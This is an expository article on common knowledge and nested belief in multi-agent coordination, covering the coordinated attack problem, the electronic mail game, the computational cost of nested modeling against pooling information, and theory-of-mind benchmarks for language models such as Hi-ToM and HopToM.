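The broom depends on messages that cannot get lost. Halpern and Moses use the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, to show what happens when messages can get lost. Two generals are camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at once, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

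General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn". On this particular night, the messenger always gets through.

| Message delivered | What its recipient learns | Why the generals still cannot attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from A to B | A wants to attack at dawn | A does not know that B received the plan |
| 2, from B to A | B received the plan | B does not know that A received the confirmation |
| 3, from A to B | A knows that B received the plan | A does not know that B received message 3 |
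| 4, from B to A | B knows that A knows that B received the plan | B does not know that A received message 4 |

Each delivery adds one layer of knowledge, but the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived. To show that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some protocol lets the generals attack safely, and let n be the smallest number of delivered messages after which they do so. n cannot be zero, because without a message B would not know about the plan. The sender of the nth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had not. Since the generals only attack together, the recipient would also attack without the nth message. Then n−1 messages would be enough, which contradicts the choice of n.

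In the muddy children puzzle, k muddy children need only E^k. The generals can reach E^k for any k if enough messengers get through, but no finite k is enough for them to coordinate an attack. Letting them attack at different times doesn't help either. Halpern and Moses prove that if a protocol guarantees that whenever one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too, then neither general ever attacks.

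A fact can still become common knowledge if it would have done so without any messages. For example, agents who share a clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. If the generals had agreed, before they separated, to attack at the next dawn whatever happened, they would not have needed a messenger.

### The electronic mail game

Real generals might accept a small risk of attacking alone. Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996) shows that the outcome then depends on whether the generals follow orders or decide for themselves.

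Suppose A knows whether the enemy is prepared, and B does not. There is a 10 percent chance that the enemy is prepared, in which case any attack fails. If the enemy is unprepared, A tells B, B confirms, A confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. A successful joint attack is worth 1, a failed attack is worth −10, and not attacking is worth 0.

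If the generals follow orders, the best orders are for A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and for B to attack after receiving at least one message. They then attack together 99 percent of the time that the enemy is unprepared, and the confirmations make no difference.

Now suppose that each general decides for himself and cares only about his own division. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, analyzed a game of this kind, and Morris and Shin apply the argument to the generals:

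1. If B receives no message, there is a 92 percent chance that the enemy is prepared, so B does not attack.
2. If A sends a message and gets no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. The chance that it was the message is slightly over 50 percent. In that case B will not attack, by step 1. Attacking would give A an expected payoff of at most −4.5, so A does not attack.
3. If B receives the first message but nothing after its confirmation, the chance that the confirmation got lost is again slightly over 50 percent. In that case A will not attack, by step 2, so B does not attack either.

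The same argument applies to any number of messages, so neither general ever attacks. If they had common knowledge that the enemy was unprepared, a joint attack would be stable, because neither general would gain by staying behind. Rubinstein concluded that players with a large but finite number of layers of "I know that you know" can be in a very different position from players with common knowledge.

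The outcome also depends on what the generals care about. Suppose A also counted a defeat of B's division as a loss of 10, and B had orders to attack after one message. A would then attack even without a confirmation, because B might have received the message and be about to attack alone. A would expect a payoff of about −4.5 from attacking and −5.0 from holding back. Agents that share one objective and follow a common protocol can coordinate over a fairly reliable channel in cases where self-interested agents cannot.

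*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more realistic message timing and to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Halpern and Moses also prove that agents who are even slightly uncertain about timing can never gain common knowledge of a new fact. Practical systems always have some timing uncertainty, so they cannot attain common knowledge in the strict sense. But most tasks do not need perfect simultaneity, and Halpern and Moses define weaker states of knowledge that suit them.

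| Kind of common knowledge | Coordination it allows | A channel that provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-bounded | All agents act within ε seconds of one another | A broadcast that everyone is certain to receive within the same ε seconds |
| Eventual | If one agent acts, every other agent acts at some time | A broadcast that everyone is certain to receive, however late |
| Timestamped | All agents act when their own clocks show a given time | A message that is certain to arrive before every clock shows that time |

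Ordinary common knowledge of φ is the weakest state X that satisfies X ≡ E(φ ∧ X), meaning X holds exactly when everyone knows both φ and X. The weaker kinds of common knowledge replace E with a less demanding condition. For time-bounded common knowledge, each agent only has to come to know φ and X within the same ε-second interval. The machines R2 and D2 could never gain common knowledge that R2 had sent a message, but they have time-bounded common knowledge of it as soon as R2 sends it.

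Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge slightly before it is safe. Halpern and Moses compare this to a distributed database whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times. Until every site has recorded it, their histories are inconsistent, and agents that act on different histories may fail to coordinate.

None of this solves the coordinated attack problem, because messages that may get lost cannot create even eventual common knowledge of the attack. A different approach replaces certainty with probability. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. Morris and Shin report that in games with finitely many players and actions, common p-belief with p close enough to 1 is enough for approximate coordination wherever common knowledge would allow coordination.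 Some such condition is also necessary when the players are self-interested. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, cautions that replacing "knows" with "believes with probability p" gives very different results depending on which definition of common knowledge one starts from.

Common p-belief, even with a high p, is less useful when agents have a continuous range of options. Morris and Shin describe agents who want to choose actions close to one another's, where some shared choices are better for everyone. If the best choice is common knowledge, the agents can always make it. If they have only common p-belief about which choice is best, however close p is to 1, the only stable outcome is a fixed convention that they follow whether or not it is best.

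*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) changes the standard definition of common knowledge so that it no longer requires simultaneity. The new definition concerns what each agent knows when a particular event happens to it, rather than what all the agents know at a single moment. For example, when Anne sends a message, she knows that when Bill receives it, he will know that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on without end. This can hold even if a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver the message, as long as the message always arrives.

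They apply this to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general learns that conditions are favorable and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive within one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. The generals do not gain common knowledge in the standard sense until sundown, which is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, the first general has it when he sends the message and the second has it when he receives the message, so each can start preparing then.

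This requires the two events to co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does. In the electronic mail game, A can send a message that B never receives, so the events do not co-occur, and the generals lack common knowledge even under the new definition.

### Knowledge that no agent works out

These results do not require any agent to reason about another agent's beliefs, because nested knowledge is a state of information. Suppose three short programs handle Charlie's deposit, Anne's signature and Bill's delivery. The first makes the deposit and then messages the second. The second signs the contract when it receives that message and then messages the third, which dispatches the goods when it receives a message. The third program only checks for a message, but once it has received one, it knows that the second knows about the deposit, because the second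 has received word of the deposit in every possible run that fits what the third has received.

A protocol can therefore guarantee nested knowledge without nested modeling, if its designer has done the reasoning in advance. Moses gives the example of a 2014 protocol by Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses for agents that must agree on 0 or 1 even though some of them may fail. The designers first had agents choose 0 when they know that some agent started with a 0. They then applied the knowledge of preconditions principle again to derive a rule for choosing 1, which roughly requires an agent to know that nobody knows of a 0. No other protocol lets agents decide earlier in some cases without making them decide later in others.

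### Does pooling make nested modeling unnecessary?

Pooling information alone works well for actions in a fixed order, as long as the shared records are accurate and everyone follows the protocol. If Anne records her signature in a shared log, and Bill delivers only after reading the entry, he has the nested knowledge he needs without modeling her. If the entry gets lost, Bill doesn't deliver, so the actions can't happen out of order. The missing delivery also reveals the problem.

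Agents with no channel cannot pool anything new, but a convention they learned beforehand is sometimes enough. Halpern and Moses cite traffic lights, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers, and designers can likewise give agents shared rules or a schedule before they start work. However, Bill cannot learn from a convention that Charlie has made a deposit at an unpredictable time. He can only guess, perhaps by considering what Anne would do if she had heard about it. His guess may be good enough if a mistake would do little harm. If he must never deliver before Anne signs, a guess is not enough, however carefully he models her.

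Unreliable channels are a weaker argument for nested modeling than they appear. The generals in the coordinated attack problem cannot find a safe way to attack by reasoning, because they lack the information they need. In the electronic mail game, reasoning about each other stops the generals from attacking, and generals who simply follow the order to attack after one message do better. More reliable delivery or a task that tolerates some risk would help the generals who follow the order.

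Nested modeling is most useful when an agent does not know what protocol its partners follow, because what a message reveals depends on why the sender might have sent it. In the number-printing task, "100" from Agent 2 gives Agent 1 the answer if Agent 2 passes on the largest number it has seen. If Agent 2 reports only its own number, Agents 3 and 4 may have larger ones. If Agent 1 does not know which rule Agent 2 follows, it could ask for all the numbers and pool them. That works if Agent 1 knows how many agents there are and they answer truthfully. If Agent 1 cannot ask, it has to estimate what Agent 2 knows and what Agent 2 expects Agent 1 to understand by "100". If the estimate is wrong, Agent 1 may print a number that is too small, and none of the messages it has received will contradict that number.

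## How fast do the costs of each route grow?

In a group of four, like the one in the number-printing task, an agent can pool the numbers or model its partners without much effort. As the group grows, the work of modeling increases faster than the work of pooling, because each new agent adds only one set of findings to the pool but has to be included in every other agent's model of its partners.

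### Counting chains and messages

A group of n agents has n(n−1)^(k−1) possible belief chains of order k, such as "A believes that B believes that C believes p" for k = 3. Any of the n agents can come first, and each later place can go to any agent except the one just before it.

The count leaves out chains that name the same agent twice in a row, because they add no information. Under the introspection axioms in the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, an agent that knows p also knows that it knows p, and an agent that does not know p knows that it does not know p.

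To pool their findings, n agents need n broadcasts if each can post to a log that all the others read, or n(n−1) messages if they can only message one another directly.

| Agents | Second-order chains | Third-order chains | Fourth-order chains | Broadcasts | Direct messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 810 | 7,290 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 380 | 7,220 | 137,180 | 20 | 380 |

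Going from five agents to ten doubles the number of broadcasts and multiplies the number of fourth-order chains by almost 23. Each agent has to consider only the chains that start with its own name, since those describe its own beliefs. In a group of ten, that is still 729 fourth-order chains for every proposition the agent cares about.

### When chains carry separate information

The table counts questions, but one answer can settle many of them. A trusted public announcement of p makes every chain about p true, so with ten agents it settles all 7,290 fourth-order chains about p at once.

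Private communication can make some of the chains true while leaving others false. Parikh's *States of Knowledge and Group Action* gives the example of Bob, who wants Ann to know about his talk but does not want her to feel obliged to come. Bob should know that Ann knows about the talk, but Ann should not know that Bob knows that she knows. So he has a student mention the talk to her without saying that Bob sent the message. A phone call from Bob would have made all the chains true, including Ann's knowledge that Bob knows that she knows, which would put pressure on her to come.

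Even without an announcement, a true chain of knowledge implies shorter ones. If A knows that B knows that C knows p, then A knows that C knows p, because A can work out that whatever B knows is true. Parikh proves that deleting agents from a true chain always leaves a true chain, so one true fourth-order chain through four different agents settles 14 shorter ones. Beliefs lack this property, because A may think that B is wrong. For agents whose information may be false, as language models' often is, a true chain therefore settles fewer others.

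Overlaps can also be hard to spot. In an example from *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces* (Hart, Heifetz and Samet, 1996), Adam takes a phone call while Eve is out and leaves her a message about it, which she has not heard. A friend then tells her that Adam does not know that she does not know that he took the call. Eve can now infer that he took it, because if there had been no call, Adam would have been certain that she did not know of one.

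The overlaps disappear when each link in the chain is "knows whether" instead of "knows that". Hart and colleagues prove that, for two agents who alternate in the chain, every combination of answers is possible, so the answers for all the shorter chains never determine the answer for the next one. Anne may or may not know whether p is true, Bill may or may not know whether she knows, and so on. An agent that asks "does my partner know the answer yet?" is asking a "knows whether" question.

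### How belief states multiply

A list of true and false chains does not capture everything that an agent may believe. For example, Anne may be sure that either p is false or Bill knows p, without being sure which. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1991), in *A model-theoretic analysis of knowledge*, give a full description with "knowledge structures", which describe a situation in layers. The bottom layer contains the plain facts. Each higher layer records which situations each agent considers possible, with those situations described using only the layers below it.

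With one proposition p and two agents, Anne and Bill, the counts are as follows.

- **Depth zero.** Either p is true or it is false, which gives 2 states.
- **Depth one.** Each agent either knows whether p is true or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.
- **Depth two.** There are now four combinations for Anne to consider, since p may be true or false and Bill may or may not know which. Her state is the set of combinations that she cannot rule out. The set must include the actual combination, but any of the other three may be in it or not, so she has 2³ = 8 possible states. Bill also has 8, and the total is 2 × 8 × 8 = 128.

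At depth three, there are 16 combinations of Bill's eight depth-two states with the two truth values of p. Anne must consider the actual combination possible, but she may or may not rule out each of the other 15, so each agent has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible states. With two truth values of p and two agents, the total number of combined states is 2 × 32,768², or about 2.1 billion. In general, an agent with m possible states at one depth has 2^(2m−1) at the next. At depth four the total is 2^131,071, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

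These figures hold only if the agents are never wrong. If they can have false beliefs, the actual combination may be missing from an agent's set, and the totals rise from 8 to 18 at depth one and from 128 to 7,938 at depth two.

An agent is in only one of these states at a time, and ordinary events produce very few of them. The totals matter when an agent does not know what its partner has seen, or when a designer wants a system to behave correctly in every possible state.

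### The difficulty of the reasoning

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a logic by how hard it is, in the worst case, to tell whether a statement is true in at least one possible situation. The textbook by Fagin and colleagues gives the results below for the standard logic of knowledge.

| What the statement may mention | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Plain facts | NP-complete |
| One agent's knowledge | NP-complete |
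| The knowledge of two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with distributed knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but finding one may take a very long time. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but theorists expect them to be even harder. EXPTIME-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

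The cost jumps when a second agent is added because a statement can then need many more worlds. If a statement says that Anne does not know some fact, she must consider possible a world where that fact is false. With one agent, a statement therefore never needs more worlds than it has symbols. With two, each of those worlds may need further worlds to represent what Bill does not know there, and those may need more for Anne, so the number of worlds can grow exponentially with the length of the statement.

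Limiting the depth of nesting limits this growth. The truth of a statement with d layers depends only on worlds within d steps of the actual one. If each world needs at most m others, about m^d worlds are enough. For any fixed d, this number is polynomial in m, and the problem is again NP-complete. The number still grows exponentially with d. With m = 20, two layers need about 400 worlds and four need about 160,000.

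Working out a group's distributed knowledge, which is what it would know if it pooled its information, is in the same difficulty class as working out what its members know about one another. Once the agents have pooled everything in public, they share one view of the world, and reasoning about their knowledge is as easy as reasoning about one agent's. Common knowledge is hard to reason about in general, but it can be very easy to create, as the announcement of p showed.

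### Planning with models inside models

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of an agent that must choose actions without seeing the full state of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions based on their expected long-run reward.

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this in 2005 to the interactive POMDP, in which the agent also keeps probabilities over models of the other agents. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) builds these models level by level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the others' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the others, a level-2 agent about level-1 models, and so on.

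One of its examples is a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Anne and Bill can each listen or open a door. Growls indicate the correct door 85 percent of the time, and a creak, which is 90 percent reliable, suggests that the other player has opened one. Whenever someone opens a door, the tiger's position is drawn again at random. Suppose Anne hears a growl on the left and no creak. To update her beliefs, she has to:

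1. work out what Bill would have done under each belief he might have had;
2. work out whether the tiger may have moved as a result;
3. consider what Bill may have heard;
4. update Bill's beliefs for him in each case.

If Bill's beliefs include a model of Anne, the fourth step contains the whole procedure again.

Solving an interactive POMDP of level l with M models at each level requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level and three levels, that is about 1,000 POMDPs. If Anne has four partners and considers ten models of each, she has 40 models at every level, and the total rises to about 64,000. Each of these POMDPs is PSPACE-hard if the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and undecidable (no algorithm solves every case) if it plans with no limit on the number of steps.

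Random sampling reduces the computation needed at each level, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of levels. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) represent beliefs with a limited number of samples. Each sample contains a model of the other agent, which has samples of its own, so the number of samples multiplies with each added level.

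The cost of nested modeling grows much more slowly when agents have no private observations to model. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes nested reasoning in an environment that both agents can see completely. A level-k plan then depends on one plan per agent at each lower level, so agents that save and reuse these plans need about 2k of them. The exponential cost comes from partners having seen different things, and pooling observations removes that difference.

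Higher levels do not guarantee a correct model either. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that this kind of recursion makes each agent assume that its beliefs are nested more deeply than its partner's. If Anne and Bill are both level-2 agents, each wrongly models the other as level 1.

Epistemic planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leaves agents with particular knowledge or beliefs, for instance so that Bill knows p and Cath does not. With two or more agents and no limit on nesting, it is undecidable too. When some agents see an action and others miss it, the model may need more worlds, and a model that can grow without limit can represent the memory of any computer program. A planner that ignores differences nested deeper than a fixed limit has finitely many situations to search, but their number grows like the totals for Anne and Bill.

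Practical planners do better by exploiting the structure of ordinary problems. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky's *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* reports that the cost of earlier methods grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. The paper's planner derives each agent's beliefs from what that agent last saw. It finds common beliefs by adding the agents' views of one another's views in rounds until nothing new appears. The number of rounds is exponential in the worst case, but averaged 3.5 or less in the paper's tests.

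In a test domain about agents' secrets, the planner took 0.13 seconds to find a plan that made a fact common belief. It took 11 seconds when everyone had to believe the fact without its becoming common belief, and 152 seconds when everyone also had to believe that everyone believed it, still without common belief.

One of their examples also shows how nested beliefs can be false. Anne looks into a box and sees the number 2. After she looks away, a hidden agent subtracts one, and then Bill looks and sees 1. Each saw the other look, so Anne believes that Bill saw a 2, and Bill believes that Anne saw a 1. They share the correct belief that the number is below 3, and as long as they act only on that belief, neither will discover the mistake about what the other saw.

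### What pooling costs

Pooling takes more computation than the number of messages suggests, because messages can be long and every agent has to read them. Suppose ten language-model agents each post 5,000 tokens, the word fragments these models process. The log then contains 50,000 tokens, and if every agent reads all of it, the group processes 500,000. Doubling the number of agents doubles the log and quadruples the total reading. In the standard transformer design, the model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. If the log outgrows the context window, the agents have to summarize it and may lose evidence.

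The agents can read less if one of them reads everything and reports the answer. Ten agents then process about 50,000 tokens in total, plus the report, but nine of them have to trust the tenth.

Drawing conclusions from the combined evidence can also be hard. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of plain facts and logical rules is co-NP-complete, so finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Suppose each of ten agents has rules about a separate set of 20 yes-or-no questions. Testing every combination of answers means trying about a million for one agent's questions and 2²⁰⁰ for all 200 questions together. Real evidence is usually far easier to reason from. If it consists of facts and simple rules of the form "if these things are true, so is that", the time needed is proportional to its length. Nested modeling has the same problem, because an agent that wants to predict its partner's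 conclusion has to work out what follows from the partner's evidence.

Planning as a team takes further computation. If each of ten agents has four possible actions, the team has 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint actions to choose from at every step. If the agents pool every observation as it arrives, they face a single POMDP, as one agent would. Planning together in advance and then acting on private observations is harder, because the plan must specify what each agent will do after every sequence of observations it might receive. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz cite a proof that this problem, the decentralized POMDP, is NEXP-complete, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

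### Reaching agreement with few messages

Agents that exchange estimates instead of evidence will eventually agree if they meet the conditions of the agreement theorems, but "eventually" might be a very long time. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that it was and proved the opposite. For two agents to agree within ε, with probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

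1/(δε²)

messages, however much evidence each agent has. To agree within 0.1 with 90 percent probability, they need on the order of 1,000. Two bits per message are enough.

The number stays small because each large disagreement leads to a lower expected error. When Anne announces her estimate, Bill can combine it with his own evidence. If his new estimate differs from hers by more than ε with probability at least δ, its expected squared error is lower than hers by at least δε². The same holds for Anne when she learns Bill's estimate. Since the error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, this can happen only about 1/(δε²) times.

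For N agents in a network, Aaronson's bound is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message must cross between any two agents. The layout of the network can matter more than the number of agents. If ten agents are all connected through one of them, d is 2 and Nd² is 40, but if they are connected in a line, d is 9 and Nd² is 810.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends such results to beliefs about many quantities at once. Agents that tell each other only which action they currently favor need on the order of 1/(εδ) rounds, regardless of the number of quantities.

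Agents can agree on an inaccurate estimate, as the XOR example showed. They can also need a lot of computation even when they exchange few messages, because each agent has to work out what every announcement implies about evidence it has not seen. Aaronson gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power. Its running time does not depend on the amount of evidence but is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that the procedure is not practical.

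### Planning over a public belief

Agents that share only part of their information can coordinate without nested models by using the common-information approach. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, consider agents that each have a private memory and also read a shared one. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared memory. Because Anne's best action may depend on what she has seen in private, the coordinator gives her a prescription rather than a single action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to each private observation she might have made.

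The agents don't need an actual coordinator, because its choices depend only on information they all have. Each agent can compute those choices and will get the same result. Anne then looks up her own private observation in her prescription and acts. She also knows Bill's prescription, so she knows what he would do for each observation he might have made, without having to work out what he believes about her.

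In their smallest example, Anne and Bill both see one shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Anne's strategy has to give an action for each of the four combinations of bits she might see, so she has 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Bill also has 16, so a search for the best pair has to compare 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. The coordinator already knows the shared bit, so each prescription only has to give an action for each of the two values of a private bit. Each agent therefore has 2² = 4 possible prescriptions, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in all. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator can do exactly as well as the best strategies in the original problem, and that its task is an ordinary POMDP with a single decision-maker.

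Pooling knowledge removes the regress of beliefs about beliefs, but the problem may still be large. With four actions and ten possible private observations, an agent has 4¹⁰ prescriptions, again about a million. The amount of computation now depends on how much the agents keep private, rather than on how many layers of belief they consider, and every observation they add to the shared memory reduces it.

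Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players must play cards in the right order, and they can communicate only through their moves and a limited number of hints about color or rank. A hint conveys more than its literal content because the player had a reason for choosing it over others.

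Foerster and colleagues' agents maintain a public belief, a probability distribution over the hidden cards based only on what everyone has seen. Suppose that under the current prescription, Anne gives Bill a hint about red if his newest card is safe to play and discards a card otherwise. Anne sees Bill's hand and gives the hint. Bill cannot see the card, but he knows the prescription, so he rules out every hand in which the card would be unsafe. Anne makes the same update, so she knows what he has learned. Foerster and colleagues point out that the recursion of interactive POMDPs is unnecessary in this setting.

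The full method takes too much computation for a game of this size, so the agents use an approximation. They keep a separate distribution for each card, estimate the updates from random samples, and use a neural network to choose a response to each private observation separately. In two-player games they averaged 24.174 points, about 9 more than the best earlier learning agents. Players who cheat by looking at their own cards average about 24.9. The agents were 40 percent less uncertain about the hidden cards when they considered the reasons for moves than when they used only the literal content of the hints.

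These results depend on a lot of agreement in advance. Nayyar and colleagues assume that:

- the agents have the same objective and the same correct model of the environment;
- a fixed protocol determines what goes into the shared memory;
- every agent remembers everything that has been in it.

The Hanabi agents trained together, so each knows the others' policies exactly. They also have common knowledge of which features of the game are public. Choosing a prescription involves some randomness, so the agents received the same random seed before the game to make them all choose the same one.

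Language-model agents that read a common log may fail to meet these conditions. One agent may have an older copy of the log or a different system prompt, and none of them has a written table of what its partners would do after every possible private observation. If Bill's copy lacks one entry, he computes a different public belief and different prescriptions from Anne's. He then reads her next move as a signal she did not send. Each agent still treats its own belief as the public one, and unless they compare beliefs, they may not notice the mismatch until they get a bad result.

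## How many layers of belief can language models track?

The estimates of how much computation nested modeling takes assume an agent that reasons correctly if it has enough time. Language models may lose track of who believes what long before they run out of computing power. To test this, researchers give a model a story in which the characters see different events, then ask what one character thinks another thinks.

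### High scores on nested questions

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of beliefs up to fourth order. In each story, five characters enter a room and leave one at a time, and each may move an object to a new container before leaving. In half of the stories, some characters later make false claims about where the object is. The model answers five questions, starting with where the object really is and ending with where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is.

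GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly. A stricter score from He and colleagues counts an answer only if the model also got every simpler question about the same story right. By that measure, models were nearly perfect on the object's real location and close to zero on questions about fourth-order beliefs. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, raised GPT-4's ordinary score by less than two points.

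Street and colleagues got a more favorable result with seven short stories about everyday social life. GPT-4 correctly judged 89 percent of true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states, compared with 90 percent for British adults. On the most deeply nested statements, GPT-4 scored 93 percent and the adults scored 82 percent. The human figures are for the majority answer to each statement, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer.

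By 2026, Hi-ToM looked solved. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu et al., 2026) introduced RecToM, a method that builds one character's view of events inside another's. To find out where Amy thinks Ben thinks a cake is, RecToM has a language model turn the story into a list of events. It removes the events Amy could not see and assumes that her beliefs stay the same until she sees or hears something new. It then builds Ben's view from Amy's version of the story, keeping only what Amy thinks he saw. The answer is the cake's final location in Ben's view. With either GPT-5.4 or the open-weight model Qwen3.5, RecToM correctly answered all 400 test questions, including 80 at fourth order.

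In these results, GPT-5.4 scored 60 percent on second-order questions and 71 percent on fourth-order questions with chain-of-thought prompting alone. If each extra layer of belief made a question harder, the fourth-order score should have been lower.

### Counting events instead of layers

A question can seem to require a reader to track more than it does, so You et al. define a question's effective order by the number of distinct events needed to answer it.

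Take the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" It contains three shorter questions: where Amy thinks the cake is, where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is. You and colleagues call these chains of names, including the full one, prefixes. For each prefix, they find the latest event that settles the answer. If s_j is the event that settles the prefix with the first j names, a question with k names has effective order

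r = |{s_1, s_2, …, s_k}|,

which is the number of different events in the list. When r = k, the question has full effective order.

If all four watched the cake's last move together, that event determines the answer for every prefix, so the effective order is one. In the following story, the same question has an effective order of four.

| Event | Who sees it | Prefix it settles | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
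| 1. Dan puts the cake in the fridge and leaves | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Fridge |
| 2. Carol moves it to the oven and leaves | Amy, Ben, Carol | Amy, Ben, Carol | Oven |
| 3. Ben moves it to the cupboard and leaves | Amy, Ben | Amy, Ben | Cupboard |
| 4. Amy moves it to a box | Amy, and Dan through the window | Amy | Box |

Amy does not notice Dan looking through the window, so she thinks that Ben thinks that Carol thinks that Dan still believes the cake is in the fridge, although Dan knows it is in the box. If Dan had not looked, the effective order would still be four, but a reader could get the right answer by considering only what Dan believes. A good test therefore has to avoid layers that share an event and answers that match those of simpler questions, since both allow shortcuts.

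You and colleagues checked Hi-ToM for both.

| Order of question | Mean effective order | Full effective order | Same answer as a shorter prefix or the real location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Third | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| Fourth | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% |

Only three of the 120 fourth-order questions require four distinct events. The last column may also explain why GPT-5.4 did better on fourth-order questions than on second-order ones, since a model that ignores some of the names is more likely to be right by accident on the longer questions.

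Layers collapse in Hi-ToM for three reasons. In 54 percent of cases, the added character saw the same deciding event as the characters already in the chain. In 33 percent, the characters left at different times, but nobody moved the object between their departures. In the remaining 13 percent, a single claim or statement settled several layers at once.

Other tests have the same problem. Only 36.2 percent of the second-order questions in ToMi, an earlier test of the same kind, have full effective order, and only 6.6 percent of those in the newer ExploreToM do. The sixth-order statements in Street et al. contain three or four nested mental states, because the count includes the respondent and every verb such as "thinks" or "wants". You et al. used a language model to label the events in those stories and estimated that the statements have a mean effective order of two. For 10 of the 21 true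 statements with at least three layers, the story states the nested mental state outright.

Tests of people have been misleading too. In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues questioned the common finding that people can follow five steps of "she thinks that he thinks", given that they manage only one or two in other kinds of recursive reasoning. People could answer some of the deeply nested questions without following the whole chain, and their scores dropped sharply on versions that prevented this shortcut.

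A score that barely falls with depth is not good evidence of deep tracking, because a model that guessed every answer would show no decline. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a two-choice test with up to seven levels of nesting. The models' accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points per level, compared with 1.7 for people.

Hi-ToM scores are also hard to reproduce. With Gemini 3 Flash, RecToM scored 98.5 percent when Lei and colleagues tested it and 67.5 percent when You and colleagues did. Hi-ToM contains two copies of each question, in different prompt formats, and for 138 of the 600 questions the copies list different correct answers. A system that gives both copies the same answer can therefore score at most 88.5 percent on the full set. These conflicting labels could explain only part of the gap between the two RecToM scores. The two teams also used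 different prompts and selections of questions.

### Questions that need every layer

To build a new test called HopToM, You and colleagues decided who would see what before writing any text. They designed ten situations involving events such as secret observation, deception, honest mistakes and news that arrives late. They then made ten variants of each with different names, settings and objects, and wrote each variant both as a narrative and as a dialogue. Each of the 200 texts comes with one question at every order from first to fifth, all with full effective order, and four control questions that have similar wording but allow a shortcut.

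In September 2026 they gave the test to four models, which had to answer in their own words without extended reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 1,000 questions with full effective order.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
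| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Two of the models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth, perhaps because of how events are arranged in the test. As in the cake story, the answers for longer chains depend on earlier events, so the answer to a fifth-order question is often one of the first locations in the text. A model that just names an early location will sometimes be right.

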